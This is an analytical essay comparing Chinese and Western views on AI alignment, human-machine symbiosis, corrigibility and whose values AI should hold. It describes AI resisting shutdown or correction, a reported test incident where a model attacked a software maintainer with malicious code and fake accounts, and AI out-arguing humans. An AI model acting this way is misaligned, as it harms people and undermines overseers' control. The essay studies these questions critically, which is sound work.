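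The argument moves too quickly from needs to *human* common sense. Having to protect its battery would teach a robot what matters to robots with batteries, but not why an old man is ashamed to have his daughter wash him. Dreyfus saw the difficulty and asked for a machine with human desires, pleasures, pains and cultural background, but that comes close to asking for a person. The argument also does not show that the machine must be superintelligent, since dogs and small children have needs and are quite good at noticing what is relevant to them.

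### Mutual benefit and mutual recognition

Xia proposes two principles for living with machines that have values of their own. The first is mutual benefit, in which each side's flourishing is a condition of the other's. In 1960, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people set the goals and computers did the routine work. Xia thinks this division of labor would fail once machines had goals too, so he wants human and machine goals to support each other.

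He suggests two ways to arrange this. The first is for humans and machines to occupy separate niches, because ecologists have found that when two species live off the same resources in the same way, one tends to drive out the other. People like sunny fields, so engineers could make machines that prefer sandy deserts. In society, machines could carry bricks, sweep floors and tighten screws while people write poems, paint and do philosophy. The second way is to give humans and machines complementary skills, so that each depends on the other. Machines might process data, for example, while people produce the electricity that machines run on.

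The second principle is mutual recognition, in which each side values the other for its own sake as well as for its usefulness. Xia points out that people have fought many wars over religion and ideology, not just resources. He draws on the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who holds that many social conflicts are struggles for recognition, and on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who defends a politics that respects differences between groups. Communities of machines would develop different local values, as human communities do, so machines would have to recognise one another too.

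Recognition needs some common ground. Honouring a poet is empty unless the person doing it shares the view that poetry is worth doing. Xia therefore wants machines to have a capacity for empathy as well as fragile bodies, so that they can share a world with people. He calls this common ground between humans and machines "trans-subjectivity", a term he takes from Zhao Tingyang.

The two principles fit together badly. Xia's machines have vulnerable bodies, their own values and a claim to recognition, but he assigns them the desert and the bricks. That looks more like how masters have usually divided work than like recognition. If the machines could choose their own niches, nothing would stop them from choosing human ones.

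Mutual benefit also lasts only as long as each side needs the other. Horses and people were useful to each other for thousands of years, until people had engines. Xia anticipates this problem and says that a superintelligence must not control the production of everything it needs, or become more general in its abilities than people are. But then people have to control what the machine can do, which is a form of the mastery that symbiosis was meant to replace.

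Xia declines to judge between the alignment and symbiosis paradigms, because alignment is for limited AI and symbiosis is for superintelligence. He connects them through a "spiral of innovation and risk", in which limited AI creates the alignment problem, and superintelligence is supposed to solve it but creates the problem of symbiosis. Solving that problem may bring new risks, such as people letting themselves degenerate until they are obsolete. Xia thinks that humanity can either halt innovation or press ahead and deal with the risks on the way, and that hesitating is useless.

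This choice is too stark. Governments have banned some technologies, such as human reproductive cloning, while allowing related research to continue. The advance assessment of AI research that Wang and Zhang want would allow the same approach to AI. One could also stop the spiral at its second step by not building machines with survival interests.

### The premises in 2026

When Xia submitted his paper in March 2024, he could write that AI acted mostly in virtual or controlled settings. Robots have since improved. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. A production line is still a controlled setting, where engineers have already removed most of what is irrelevant. Artificial Analysis describes a more informative test in *Can language models drive a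 humanoid robot?* (November 2026). It gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A system with no hunger, pain or metabolism could therefore often pick out what mattered for a physical task. The 39 failures still partly support Dreyfus's argument, and nursing is much harder than these tasks.

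The proposed division of work looks worse than it did in 2024, because machines have entered the artists' niche. Writing and painting were among the first things language and image models did well, while sweeping an untidy room is still difficult for a robot. The music service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days, but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

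Xia holds that limited AI fails because it doesn't understand people, and that only a superintelligence would understand them and still follow its own aims. The most serious evidence against him is a case in the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), which fits neither claim. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

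A lack of common sense does not explain this very well, and the model had no body to protect. A system can apparently identify an action as harmful and still take it, long before it becomes the kind of creature Xia describes. Giving it a body and needs would not obviously help, and might add a motive for resisting correction.

The same case poses a difficulty for Sun and Wang, who think current alignment is "flat" because machines learn values through instructions and feedback scores. They expect real alignment to become possible once machines can also take in movement, voices and facial expressions. More senses might well make a robot a better nurse, but the model in the institute's test could already describe what was wrong with its behaviour.

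### Two subjects, one with an expiry date

Sun and Wang would bring humans and AI into balance before considering which values pass between them. They want people to give AI an equal place in dialogue and to test whether the two sides keep the same intentions when their tasks conflict. Institutions would also treat AI as one of society's subjects, which they could supervise and sanction. They compare this to "genetic engineering" for future AI, because present systems are at most quasi-subjects.

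Sun and Wang argue that human values grew out of the efforts of mortal creatures to seek what helped them and avoid what hurt them. When people design AI, however, they project onto it their wish to escape their own limits, and so imagine a being with endless life and power. Sun and Wang doubt that such a being could share human values. They propose giving each AI model four limits, most of which have some counterpart in human life.

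| Limit | What Sun and Wang propose | What people live with |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A "decay function" that gradually weakens the model until it stops working | Everyone dies, but nobody else designs the date |
| Capability | Boundaries on what the model can know and do | Natural limits, and licences for dangerous activities |
| Resources | Caps on a model's size, computing power and use of data | Taxes, rationing and rules against monopolies |
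| Influence | Impact assessments, and warnings when risks begin to spread | Term limits and caps on campaign spending |

Limits on resources and influence are compatible with equality. A citizen who may not buy every newspaper in the country is still an equal citizen, because the rule applies to everyone. Limits on capability are harder to reconcile with equality if one side sets them for the other. A built-in expiry date is the hardest to reconcile, because people who decide in advance when someone else will cease to exist are not treating that person as an equal.

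Sun and Wang partly concede this. They write that equality of standing can exist only at the level of ideas and does not oblige people to expand AI's abilities without limit. This is a reasonable answer for today's models, because few people think that retiring one wrongs it. But they offer the scheme as preparation for AI that might have its own judgements and interests, and for such AI, equality in theory would conflict with expiry in practice.

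The best defence offered for building an expiry date into AI is that mortality would give it something in common with people. This works only if the system minds expiring. Otherwise, the expiry date is just a safety device and teaches the system nothing about human life. But a system that minds expiring has a reason to resist, as in Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), where a company limits its artificial people to four years of life as a precaution and some of them come back to demand more.

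The mechanism also has practical faults. In its last years, a reservoir system that slowly got worse would endanger the city, so a fixed retirement date and a tested successor would be safer. Sun and Wang take inspiration from "model decay", and mention that OpenAI's o1 did not consistently outdo the earlier GPT-4 on some tasks. They repeat a conjecture that OpenAI did this on purpose. But a new model that is worse than an old one at some tasks has not decayed. A model's parameters don't wear out, although its knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes.

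Expiry would also apply to individual models, but companies often replace their models and train new ones on much of the same material. Anyone who downloaded an openly released model, such as DeepSeek-R1, could keep a copy and try to remove the decay function. Caps on computing power would better restrain a whole series of models, because each new model needs a great deal of it. A government could impose such caps without calling AI a subject. A defender of mastery could accept all four limits and still reject the philosophy behind them.

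### Does symbiosis need a higher norm?

*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment* (2026) replies to two critics of value alignment, Xia and Li Yaming. In *"Value Alignment" or "Reason Alignment"?* (2025), Li Yaming objects to the belief that an AI system will act rightly once it has human values, arguing that value is hard to define and that the approach leaves little room for duties. Someone who promised to visit a sick friend has a reason to go, even if staying at home would produce slightly more of whatever people value. Li Yaming would therefore explain values through right action and right action through reasons, and align AI with reasons.

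The reply classes symbiosis and reason alignment as bottom-up methods that cannot replace top-down design. It proposes a "meta-value" for judging all other values, which is that AI should act only in ways that humans and machines living together could accept as a universal rule. Under this norm, every particular goal is incomplete and open to revision, but anyone who wants to revise one must give the fullest reasons they can. Symbiosis and reason alignment then become parts of value alignment instead of alternatives to it.

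The reply is right that Xia needs such a norm. Cattle and farmers help each other survive, and there are far more cattle than there would be without farming. A superintelligence that kept people fed, numerous and penned in could meet a crude standard of mutual benefit in the same way. Xia's principle of recognition is supposed to exclude this, but he does not say which values deserve recognition. Human societies that respect differences still forbid some customs and need a standard for doing so, and it is hard to see how machines could be exempt from such a standard.

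However, this norm is too abstract to settle much. The reservoir system might propose that the most experienced controller should stay in place during flood season, while the engineers might propose that people may always replace a controller. Both rules are universal, so people can't use the norm to choose between them until they decide how much human control matters.

Requiring an AI system to give reasons for changing its goals is also weaker protection than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system that had to justify each change might simply be good at justifying them. A machine whose values grew from below, as Xia imagines, would also still need a reason to accept the norm.

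### A contract with superintelligence

Yang Qingfeng has since led a Fudan University team that tries to supply such a reason. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that humans and superintelligent AI should live under an "intelligent contract". They argue that states made "negative" contracts in the past because scarcity and danger forced them to, and that a state could abandon them once it became strong enough. The new contract would be positive, with a good life together as its purpose. The Chinese edition describes this as a move from one-way "alignment" to a two-way "shared contract" (*gongqi*).

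Yang and colleagues imagine a future society with three groups of people. Some have merged their thinking with AI through brain implants, some audit the machines' underlying logic, and some live in "ecological reserves" and refuse all enhancement. Whenever the parties revise the contract, a resident of a reserve would have the same voting weight as a superintelligence. This equality is practical, because unequal weights would turn the contract into a command, and a superintelligence would have no reason to obey a command from people much weaker than itself.

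But the team also wants to guarantee "humanity's ultimate decision-making authority". When an AI system meets a conflict it cannot resolve, it must suspend its decision and refer the matter to a committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, with wider public participation. Their example is a system that ought to break down a door to rescue someone but also ought to respect private property. The committee's ruling then becomes a new axiom in the system. (A committee that deliberates properly would be too slow for the person behind the door, or for a reservoir in flood.)

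Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that the future of human-machine relations is "not a question of who controls whom". This is hard to reconcile with the committee, which gives humans the final ruling as well as a vote. Even if the vote is treated as a legislature that includes AI, and the committee as a court of human judges, the court would also be making law, because it could write new axioms into the AI.

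Equal votes also raise the problem of how to count superintelligences. If each copy had a vote, a superintelligence that could run a million copies of itself might win every time. If all the copies shared one vote, people could always outvote the superintelligence, and it would have little reason to consider the contract fair.

Equal votes also do not explain why the stronger side would keep the contract. Yang and colleagues draw on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people submit to a common power because life without one is dangerous for everybody. His argument assumed a rough equality, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. A superintelligence that people could not harm would need reasons other than fear to respect the contract, such as caring about people or about keeping promises, and giving it those reasons is the alignment problem itself.

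The team's advice on timing is sounder. They retell a story from the *Han Feizi*, a political classic of the third century BCE, in which the physician Bian Que warns a duke of an illness in his skin, then in his muscles, and then in his stomach. The duke ignores him each time. When the illness reaches the marrow, Bian Que can do nothing more and flees. If people want terms with a superintelligence, they should settle them while they can still refuse to build it. But they would then be setting the terms alone, which is closer to mastery than to a contract.

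### Human control in Western debates

Western researchers have mostly treated control as a question of corrigibility, meaning whether an AI system accepts correction and shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues looked for a design that would give a system no incentive to resist shutdown, but found none that was fully satisfactory.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, offered a partial answer in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it is uncertain what those are. Suppose the reservoir system estimates that opening the gates early has an 80 per cent chance of bringing the city a benefit of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of doing harm of 20. The expected value of acting alone is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the system first lets an engineer stop the plan, and the engineer does so only when it is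 harmful, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the system has a reason to keep the off switch working. That reason disappears if the system is certain that it is right, or if the engineer makes too many mistakes. An engineer who wrongly stopped half of the good plans would reduce the 8 to 4, no better than acting alone.

Xia mentions Russell's approach as another attempt at alignment, but it is nearly the opposite of his own. The machine in the off-switch game has no stake in staying on, while enactive AI would be designed to have one. Xia proposes enactive AI as a remedy for machines' lack of common sense, but that stake is a concern for anyone who wants machines to accept correction.

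Western policy statements in 2026 come close to the Chinese case for mastery. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, describes a draft that ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

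Burnham says nearly the same thing on this point as the *Qiushi* commentary and the official Chinese statements on human control. Some Western scholars also hold that AI is by nature a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, rejects the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Microsoft's draft does not depend on who is right, because requiring a model to accept shutdown is useful whether the model is a tool or an agent.

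Coexistence has Western defenders too, including the philosopher Simon Friederich, whom Xia cites. In *Symbiosis, Not Alignment, as the Goal for Liberal Democracies* (2024), Friederich argues that very capable AI would be dangerous even if it always tried to do what its operators wanted, because it would give them enormous power. Someone would eventually abuse that power, perhaps causing permanent dystopia. If liberal democracies allow such AI at all, Friederich would rather they develop it as a social project over generations, so that it lives in symbiosis with people without simply obeying its operators.

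Friederich's symbiosis mainly protects against human rulers, and Xia's against hostile machines. Friederich's worry applies directly to mastery, in China or anywhere else, because some company or government will control the off switch. An obedient reservoir system would flood a district that had voted against the mayor if he ordered it to.

A system free to overrule the mayor could also overrule the engineers when they were right. But a system can refuse an order without resisting shutdown. It could decline to flood the district, say so openly, and still let the mayor switch it off. He would then have to find people willing to open the gates by hand.

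## Values: whether AI should copy human values, and whose

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that giving human values to a very capable AI is one of the most dangerous things people could do, because people fight one another over their desires and values. Most alignment researchers, by contrast, would be glad if an AI running a reservoir refused to flood a district because it gave some weight to the people who live there.

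### Zhao Tingyang's warning

Zhao's 2018 essay on superintelligence dealt with safety more than values. According to Ding's *The Bostrom of China?*, it set conditions for living with a superintelligence. Energy would have to be so plentiful that humans and machines never competed for it. Any AI system that tried to change its own programming would trigger a kind of self-destruction bomb. The world would also need a new politics, which Zhao calls *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

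In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019), Zhao argues that the danger would come from a machine's self-consciousness, not its abilities. A machine that could reflect on its own system could give itself new rules. The danger would be greatest if it also learned to want, feel and value things as people do, since Zhao thinks all hostility comes from what people want and value. He expanded on self-consciousness in a 2022 book. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou explains that the "myth" of the title is about a machine that becomes a subject with free will, and the "elegy" is for the humans it displaces.

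Zhao criticised alignment itself in a talk at Tsinghua University in June 2025. The news site The Paper published an edited transcript that July, and nfultz (2026) quotes the main passage in English in a forum post. Zhao said that aligning AI with human nature and values carries a risk of "human species suicide", because human beings are selfish, greedy and cruel. He thought AI was closer to the being Mencius described, whose nature is good, because it has no selfish genes.

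Zhao opposes giving a superintelligence an ethical code for three reasons. Human values conflict, so an AI that adopted some people's values would oppose or despise people with different ones. An AI with emotions and values would also make human conflicts worse. And a self-aware AI would put its own interests first, so it would delete a code that served only human beings, as people delete a computer virus.

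The third reason is hard to reconcile with the talk, because a machine that deletes its code to gain more freedom must already want freedom. If AI has no selfish desires unless people supply them, it has no motive to delete that code.

### Restraint, indifference and selfish genes

Zhao also said in the talk that almost all religions tell people to restrain their desires. But people created and follow those religions, so human values include restraint as well as greed. Engineers could try to teach a machine the restraint and leave out the greed. Zhao could answer that people have also fought wars over which restraints God requires. Those wars are a good reason to be careful about which values an AI learns, but some values, such as a reluctance to kill, are much less likely than others to lead to war.

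Zhao would rather a superintelligence had no desires, emotions or values at all, and he compares such a mind to the Buddha's. In the novel *Journey to the West*, the gods cannot control the Monkey King, who stops being a threat only when he attains Buddhahood. The comparison leaves out the Buddha's compassion. A mind with no preferences whatever would have no more reason to spare a village than to drown it. (For much of the novel, a monk controls the Monkey King with a golden band that tightens around his head.)

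A machine can also do great harm without hostility. Suppose a province tells an AI system to eliminate malaria and lets it work unsupervised. The system drains every wetland, and the fishing villages starve. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) summarises a book by Yang Qingfeng, who thinks the greatest threat is "not malevolence but autonomous logic", since a superintelligence that pursued human goals without limit could bring civilisation down. Zhao recommended the book, adding that every response to superintelligence has faults and might fail.

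The remark about genes is true, but language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of selfishness and cruelty, so unaligned models would not be innocent. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, discusses the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Companies and users do select among models, but they often choose the obliging ones, much as farmers bred docile cattle. Hendrycks's argument is more worrying for systems that copy themselves without anyone choosing which copies survive.

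Developers also cannot protect an AI system from human wickedness by keeping the system ignorant of it. Liu Chao, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, gives the example of a household robot in the manuscript of a newspaper article, Liu (2023). The robot should refuse to fill a sugar jar with arsenic and put it in the cupboard, but it may fill a box labelled "poison" with cockroach pills. To tell the two requests apart, it has to understand murder, but it can understand a murderer's motive without sharing it, as detectives do.

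Zhao's warning is most convincing against machines that learn their aims by imitating what people do. Liu Chao raises the same problem for Stuart Russell's proposal that AI should satisfy human preferences, since people have often preferred war. But people can disapprove of their own behaviour, so an AI could instead learn from what they endorse after reflection. A February 2026 commentary in China Daily still treats aligning superintelligence with human expectations as the real long-term challenge. It rejects only the current method of training models on human feedback, because this will probably not work on a superintelligence.

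### Transsubjectivity

Zhao's concept of *transsubjectivity* (*kua zhutixing*) concerns how people with conflicting values could come to agree. It is part of his work on exchange between cultures, which also led to a correspondence with the French anthropologist Alain Le Pichon. In *Stepping out of Monotheistic Religion, but not yet out of Monotheism*, Xiao and Liu describe these letters as a three-year experiment in dialogue.

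European philosophers use *intersubjectivity* for what separate subjects share when they understand one another. Zhao thinks this is not enough, because people can understand each other perfectly and still reject each other's values. In *transsubjectivity*, each side lets the other change how it thinks, and they arrive at something neither had before. Suppose a bride's parents want a church wedding and the groom's want the couple to bow to his ancestors. The families could understand each other's reasons and still disagree. They would reach transsubjectivity if they designed a new ceremony together and came to care about it.

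Zhao connects this with a standard of progress he calls "Confucian improvement", under which everybody has to gain. This is more demanding than what economists call a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An AI tutor that helped pupils in Shanghai and did nothing for pupils in Gansu would be a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one.

Xia's proposal for value symbiosis extends transsubjectivity to machines, but Zhao's own warning makes this difficult. If a machine ought to have no values, it has none to contribute to such an exchange and none that the other side could change.

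### Xu Yingjin's two kinds of model

Even if AI should learn some human values, someone has to decide whose. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, discusses this question in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* (2025). He compares one policy for AI models to the Zhou dynasty, whose kings let regional lords govern in their own ways, and another to the Qin dynasty, whose emperor imposed one system on everybody.

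DeepSeek follows the "Zhou" policy because anyone can download its models, run them locally and train them to suit local values. People with bad intentions can also remove the safeguards. ChatGPT follows the "Qin" policy because OpenAI keeps the model and checks its output centrally. This protects the safeguards but imposes one rather simple set of values on very different users.

Xu wants an AI system that respects cultural differences but rejects extreme and harmful ideas. To separate the two, he contrasts prejudgement (*qianjian*) with prejudice (*pianjian*). He takes the concept of prejudgement from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that people can understand new things only by starting from expectations they already have. Xu defines a prejudgement as a quick classification that saves mental effort. He says it becomes a prejudice when someone holds on to it despite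 striking evidence against it.

Quick classifications can be useful. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that German students judged the relative sizes of American cities better than American students did, apparently by assuming that the cities they had heard of were larger. Xu gives the example of a model that expects couriers to be in a rush. This prejudgement is harmless at first, but it becomes a prejudice if the model is given a photograph of a courier politely handing over a parcel and still writes that he is rushing, instead of describing what the photograph shows.

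This definition is useful because an engineer can test for it by giving a model a counterexample and checking whether its answer changes. But it works better for beliefs than for values. A counterexample can't disprove parents' view that their daughter ought to marry, because that view isn't a prediction.

Xu's list of harmful ideas has a similar problem. It includes terrorism and xenophobia, which most people would reject, but also separatism and subversion. Whether separatism or subversion is harmful depends a good deal on which state someone wants to leave or overthrow.

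### The unmarried woman

On 6 March 2025, Xu posed as an unmarried woman past the usual age for marriage in a conversation with DeepSeek. The woman earned 20,000 yuan a month, owned a home, loved dogs and music, and was in no hurry to marry. Xu asked whether she should marry soon, as her parents wished. DeepSeek advised her to put herself first and said her present life was right if she woke up looking forward to the day. It also advised her to keep her options open, without idealising marriage or demonising single life.

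Xu considers this a typically Western liberal answer because it mentions no duty to raise children or continue the community. He concludes that online Chinese writing about marriage reflects the outlook of urban middle-class women, and that Confucians have lost most of their influence there. He thinks open models, like closed ones, inevitably take on the values of the text they are trained on.

The test is a single prompt, which is too little evidence for the conclusion. Xu also encouraged the answer by describing the woman as comfortable, content and unhurried. He could have asked the question from the point of view of a woman who longed for children, or of her father. He did not try to separate the influence of Chinese web pages from that of English text or later training.

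An answer can also be Chinese without being Confucian. Chinese couples registered about 6.1 million marriages in 2024, less than half the 2013 number. If many Chinese women now hold the views DeepSeek expressed, its answer may have described Chinese society accurately. Xu's complaint would then be that DeepSeek should have taught her better values, not that its values were foreign.

DeepSeek did better on Xu's second test. He praised the novelist Liu Qing for using a measure word for plants, *cu* ("cluster"), to describe a group of village girls. ChatGPT replied by discussing how personal space varies between cultures. DeepSeek explained the plant metaphor and compared it with a line from the ancient *Book of Songs*. But when Xu asked both to continue a story set at the end of the Han dynasty, DeepSeek cast vulnerable people as villains until he objected, while ChatGPT avoided this from the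 start.

Xu blames such failures on "behaviourism", the theory that psychologists should study stimuli and responses and ignore what happens in between. He thinks language models have the same flaw and that alignment requires another kind of AI, with separate parts for memory, perception and reasoning. Some of his evidence is out of date. He relies on a 2024 report that ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 characters at a time and so could not follow a long novel. Leading models can now process several novels at once, and some assistants keep memories between conversations. Models may still be prejudiced in Xu's sense, but short memory no longer explains why.

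### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Each model answered 20 times in each condition, in English and in Chinese, with and without being told that it was Chinese or American.

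The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on the first questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans on the second. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers follow the same pattern, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. They also adjusted for people and models that rate everything high or low.

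All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese participants, with a similarity gap of 0.30 on the World Values Survey questions. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China, and on the first questionnaire a model's country of origin made no clear difference. Using Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese narrowed the gap slightly.

However, national averages are a crude standard. On the first questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. Haslett and colleagues checked this and found that every model tilted much more strongly toward the American answers than the Chinese averages did. They also left out questions about political regimes because there were no Chinese answers to compare. A model may also rate divorce as justifiable on a ten-point scale but still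 advise a particular couple to stay together.

Other researchers have used the dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as how readily people accept unequal power. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that two DeepSeek models and GPT-5 were close to American survey answers and stayed far from Chinese ones, even in Chinese or with a prompt to answer as a Chinese person would. Curiously, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could be moved acceptably close to either country. On this measure, some American models adapted to China better than DeepSeek did. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

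*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reaches a different conclusion, using statements from debates instead of survey questions. It finds that DeepSeek and Alibaba's model Qwen together closely reflect Chinese values, although DeepSeek alone resembled the American models in its low acceptance of unequal power and was the most indulgent of all the models. The paper suggests that the two models may express different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture. That is possible, but their average may also be close to Chinese values only because the models err in opposite directions.

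A model might also be able to predict Chinese people's opinions without giving those opinions as its own answers. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tests this by giving models the age, sex, income, education, ethnicity and political leaning of real survey participants in China and the United States. The models had to answer controversial questions as those people would. Overall, DeepSeek's simulations did not differ significantly from those of Qwen, GPT-4o and Llama.

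Most of these studies therefore support Xu's suspicion that a Chinese developer's model does not necessarily reflect Chinese values. They support his explanation less strongly, because none of them traces a model's answer back to its training text.

### Core socialist values

Chinese law also requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI services to "uphold core socialist values". This requirement is in Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the measures. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research or products that people there cannot use.

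The Communist Party announced the twelve core socialist values in 2012. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the country. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society, while patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness are for individuals. An American could accept nearly all of these words, but the list doesn't define them, and the Party and its liberal critics disagree about what "democracy" and "freedom" mean.

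The rest of the article forbids content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and several other characteristics.

In 2024 the standards committee TC260 turned these duties into tests. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions to check what its model generates. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another sample, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore cannot comply by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

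DeepSeek's advice to the unmarried woman breaks none of these rules. Filial piety is not among the twelve values, and the article doesn't require anyone to have children. So a model can comply with the law and still answer questions about divorce much as an American would.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) comes closest to a political measurement. It compares DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok on moral dilemmas. In Mandarin, DeepSeek judged behaviour in dilemmas about institutions more strictly than the Western models did, with an average acceptability rating of 2.36 against 2.84, but it was more lenient about dilemmas between individuals, at 2.12 against 1.79. In English, the ratings for institutional dilemmas were closer, at 2.71 for DeepSeek and 2.94 for the Western models.

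DeepSeek was stricter about institutions but not about personal dilemmas, as one would expect it to be if it had absorbed a stricter morality overall. The paper therefore attributes the pattern to moderation of particular kinds of content in the Mandarin training. A second study also found DeepSeek stricter about institutions, but its data on personal dilemmas were about four times as likely if the models did not differ as if they did. The effects were small, but the pattern is what one would expect if developers had adjusted a model on sensitive subjects and left most of its outlook alone.

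### Could everyone share the same values?

Liu Chao thinks people cannot simply impose their values on AI. Humans have published their plans for controlling AI on the internet, where a capable system can read them along with the likely ways around them. Liu therefore wants people to talk openly with future AI and agree on values that suit both sides. Liu proposes exploring, changing and creating as the common goal, since curiosity may replace survival as the main drive of an advanced intelligence.

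Liu suggests measuring how much each person explores, changes and creates, and using the result to judge whether their conduct fits the shared values. A man recovering from a stroke would score badly, and so would the daughter who gave up her job to nurse him. Liu also hopes that AI will gently unify human values through education and behaviour modification. Sun and Wang fear this kind of influence, which they would call reverse value alignment.

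In *The Goal of AI Value Alignment* (2026), Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu look to game theory for agreement. They argue that AI should follow "natural justice", a term they take from the British economist Ken Binmore. They treat similar encounters as rounds of one long game, in which an AI agent should cooperate in the first round, then reward agents who behaved well and punish those who did not. If the agent itself behaved badly, it should make up for this by cooperating.

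They find this rule in many traditions. They cite the Confucian and Mohist advice to love others as support for cooperation. Their example of reciprocity is Confucius's saying that one should repay injury with uprightness and kindness with kindness. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether the "people" one should love in the *Analects* included everybody or only the upper classes. They choose the universal reading because they are looking for universal values, so the text cannot serve as independent evidence for those values.

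Their account of fairness also leaves room for cultures to disagree, because it defines a fair bargain as one that gives everyone equal *weighted* gains, with culture setting the weights. Suppose a father and daughter save twelve hours a week by sharing the housework. With equal weights, each gets six hours. If their culture counts each of his hours at half the value of hers, he gets eight and she gets four, because his eight count as four. An AI that followed natural justice would therefore still need someone to tell it which weights to use.

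Gan and Peng themselves ask whether AI would keep to the rule if people became too weak to affect the outcome of the game. Reciprocity gives it little reason to do so, because it could no longer expect people to reward or punish it.

### Western pluralists

Gan and Peng take their three methods for choosing values from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel argued in 2020 that to align AI, people need principles that those with different moralities could accept as fair, and don't have to discover the one true morality first. They could look for values that all cultures already share, such as some human rights. They could ask what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Or they could vote and negotiate.

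Gan and Peng predict that all three methods would select natural justice, but nobody has held a vote to test this. Liu Chao objects that Gabriel's methods assume people are rational. That is a fair worry about what voters might choose, but people adopt procedures such as negotiation partly because nobody is perfectly rational.

Tan Zhi Xuan, a Singaporean AI researcher, rejects the idea that AI should satisfy preferences. In a 2024 paper, Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor guide to what people value, and that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A tutor and a salesman, for example, have different duties even if they serve the same customer. This view is closer to Confucian thinking than most Western proposals are, though many Confucian roles are inherited rather than negotiated.

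*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) criticises alignment research for focusing mostly on preventing harm, much as psychology used to focus mostly on illness. The paper, whose contributors include researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should also support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe. Because people disagree about flourishing, it proposes that users and communities choose what their AI aims for, with oversight spread across many centres.

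They add this last condition because they fear paternalism. Users may ask an assistant to hold them to their long-term goals, but a company should not decide those goals for them. On this view, the woman in Xu's test could choose a Confucian adviser that reminded her of her parents at every opportunity, but her parents could not choose it for her.

A Confucian might reply that this arrangement already settles the question in favour of the individual. Laukkonen and colleagues also say that communities should have a choice, but a family is a small community, and the members of this one disagree. Xu's "Zhou" policy has the same difficulty. If local users may train the model to suit local values, someone must decide whether the daughter or her parents count as the local users.

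### What people value and where values come from

Many of these disputes are about the content of values, such as whether loyalty matters more than equality. Questionnaires can measure people's views on such questions fairly well. Others are about where values come from and what gives them authority. People can disagree about these even when they want an AI system to do the same thing.

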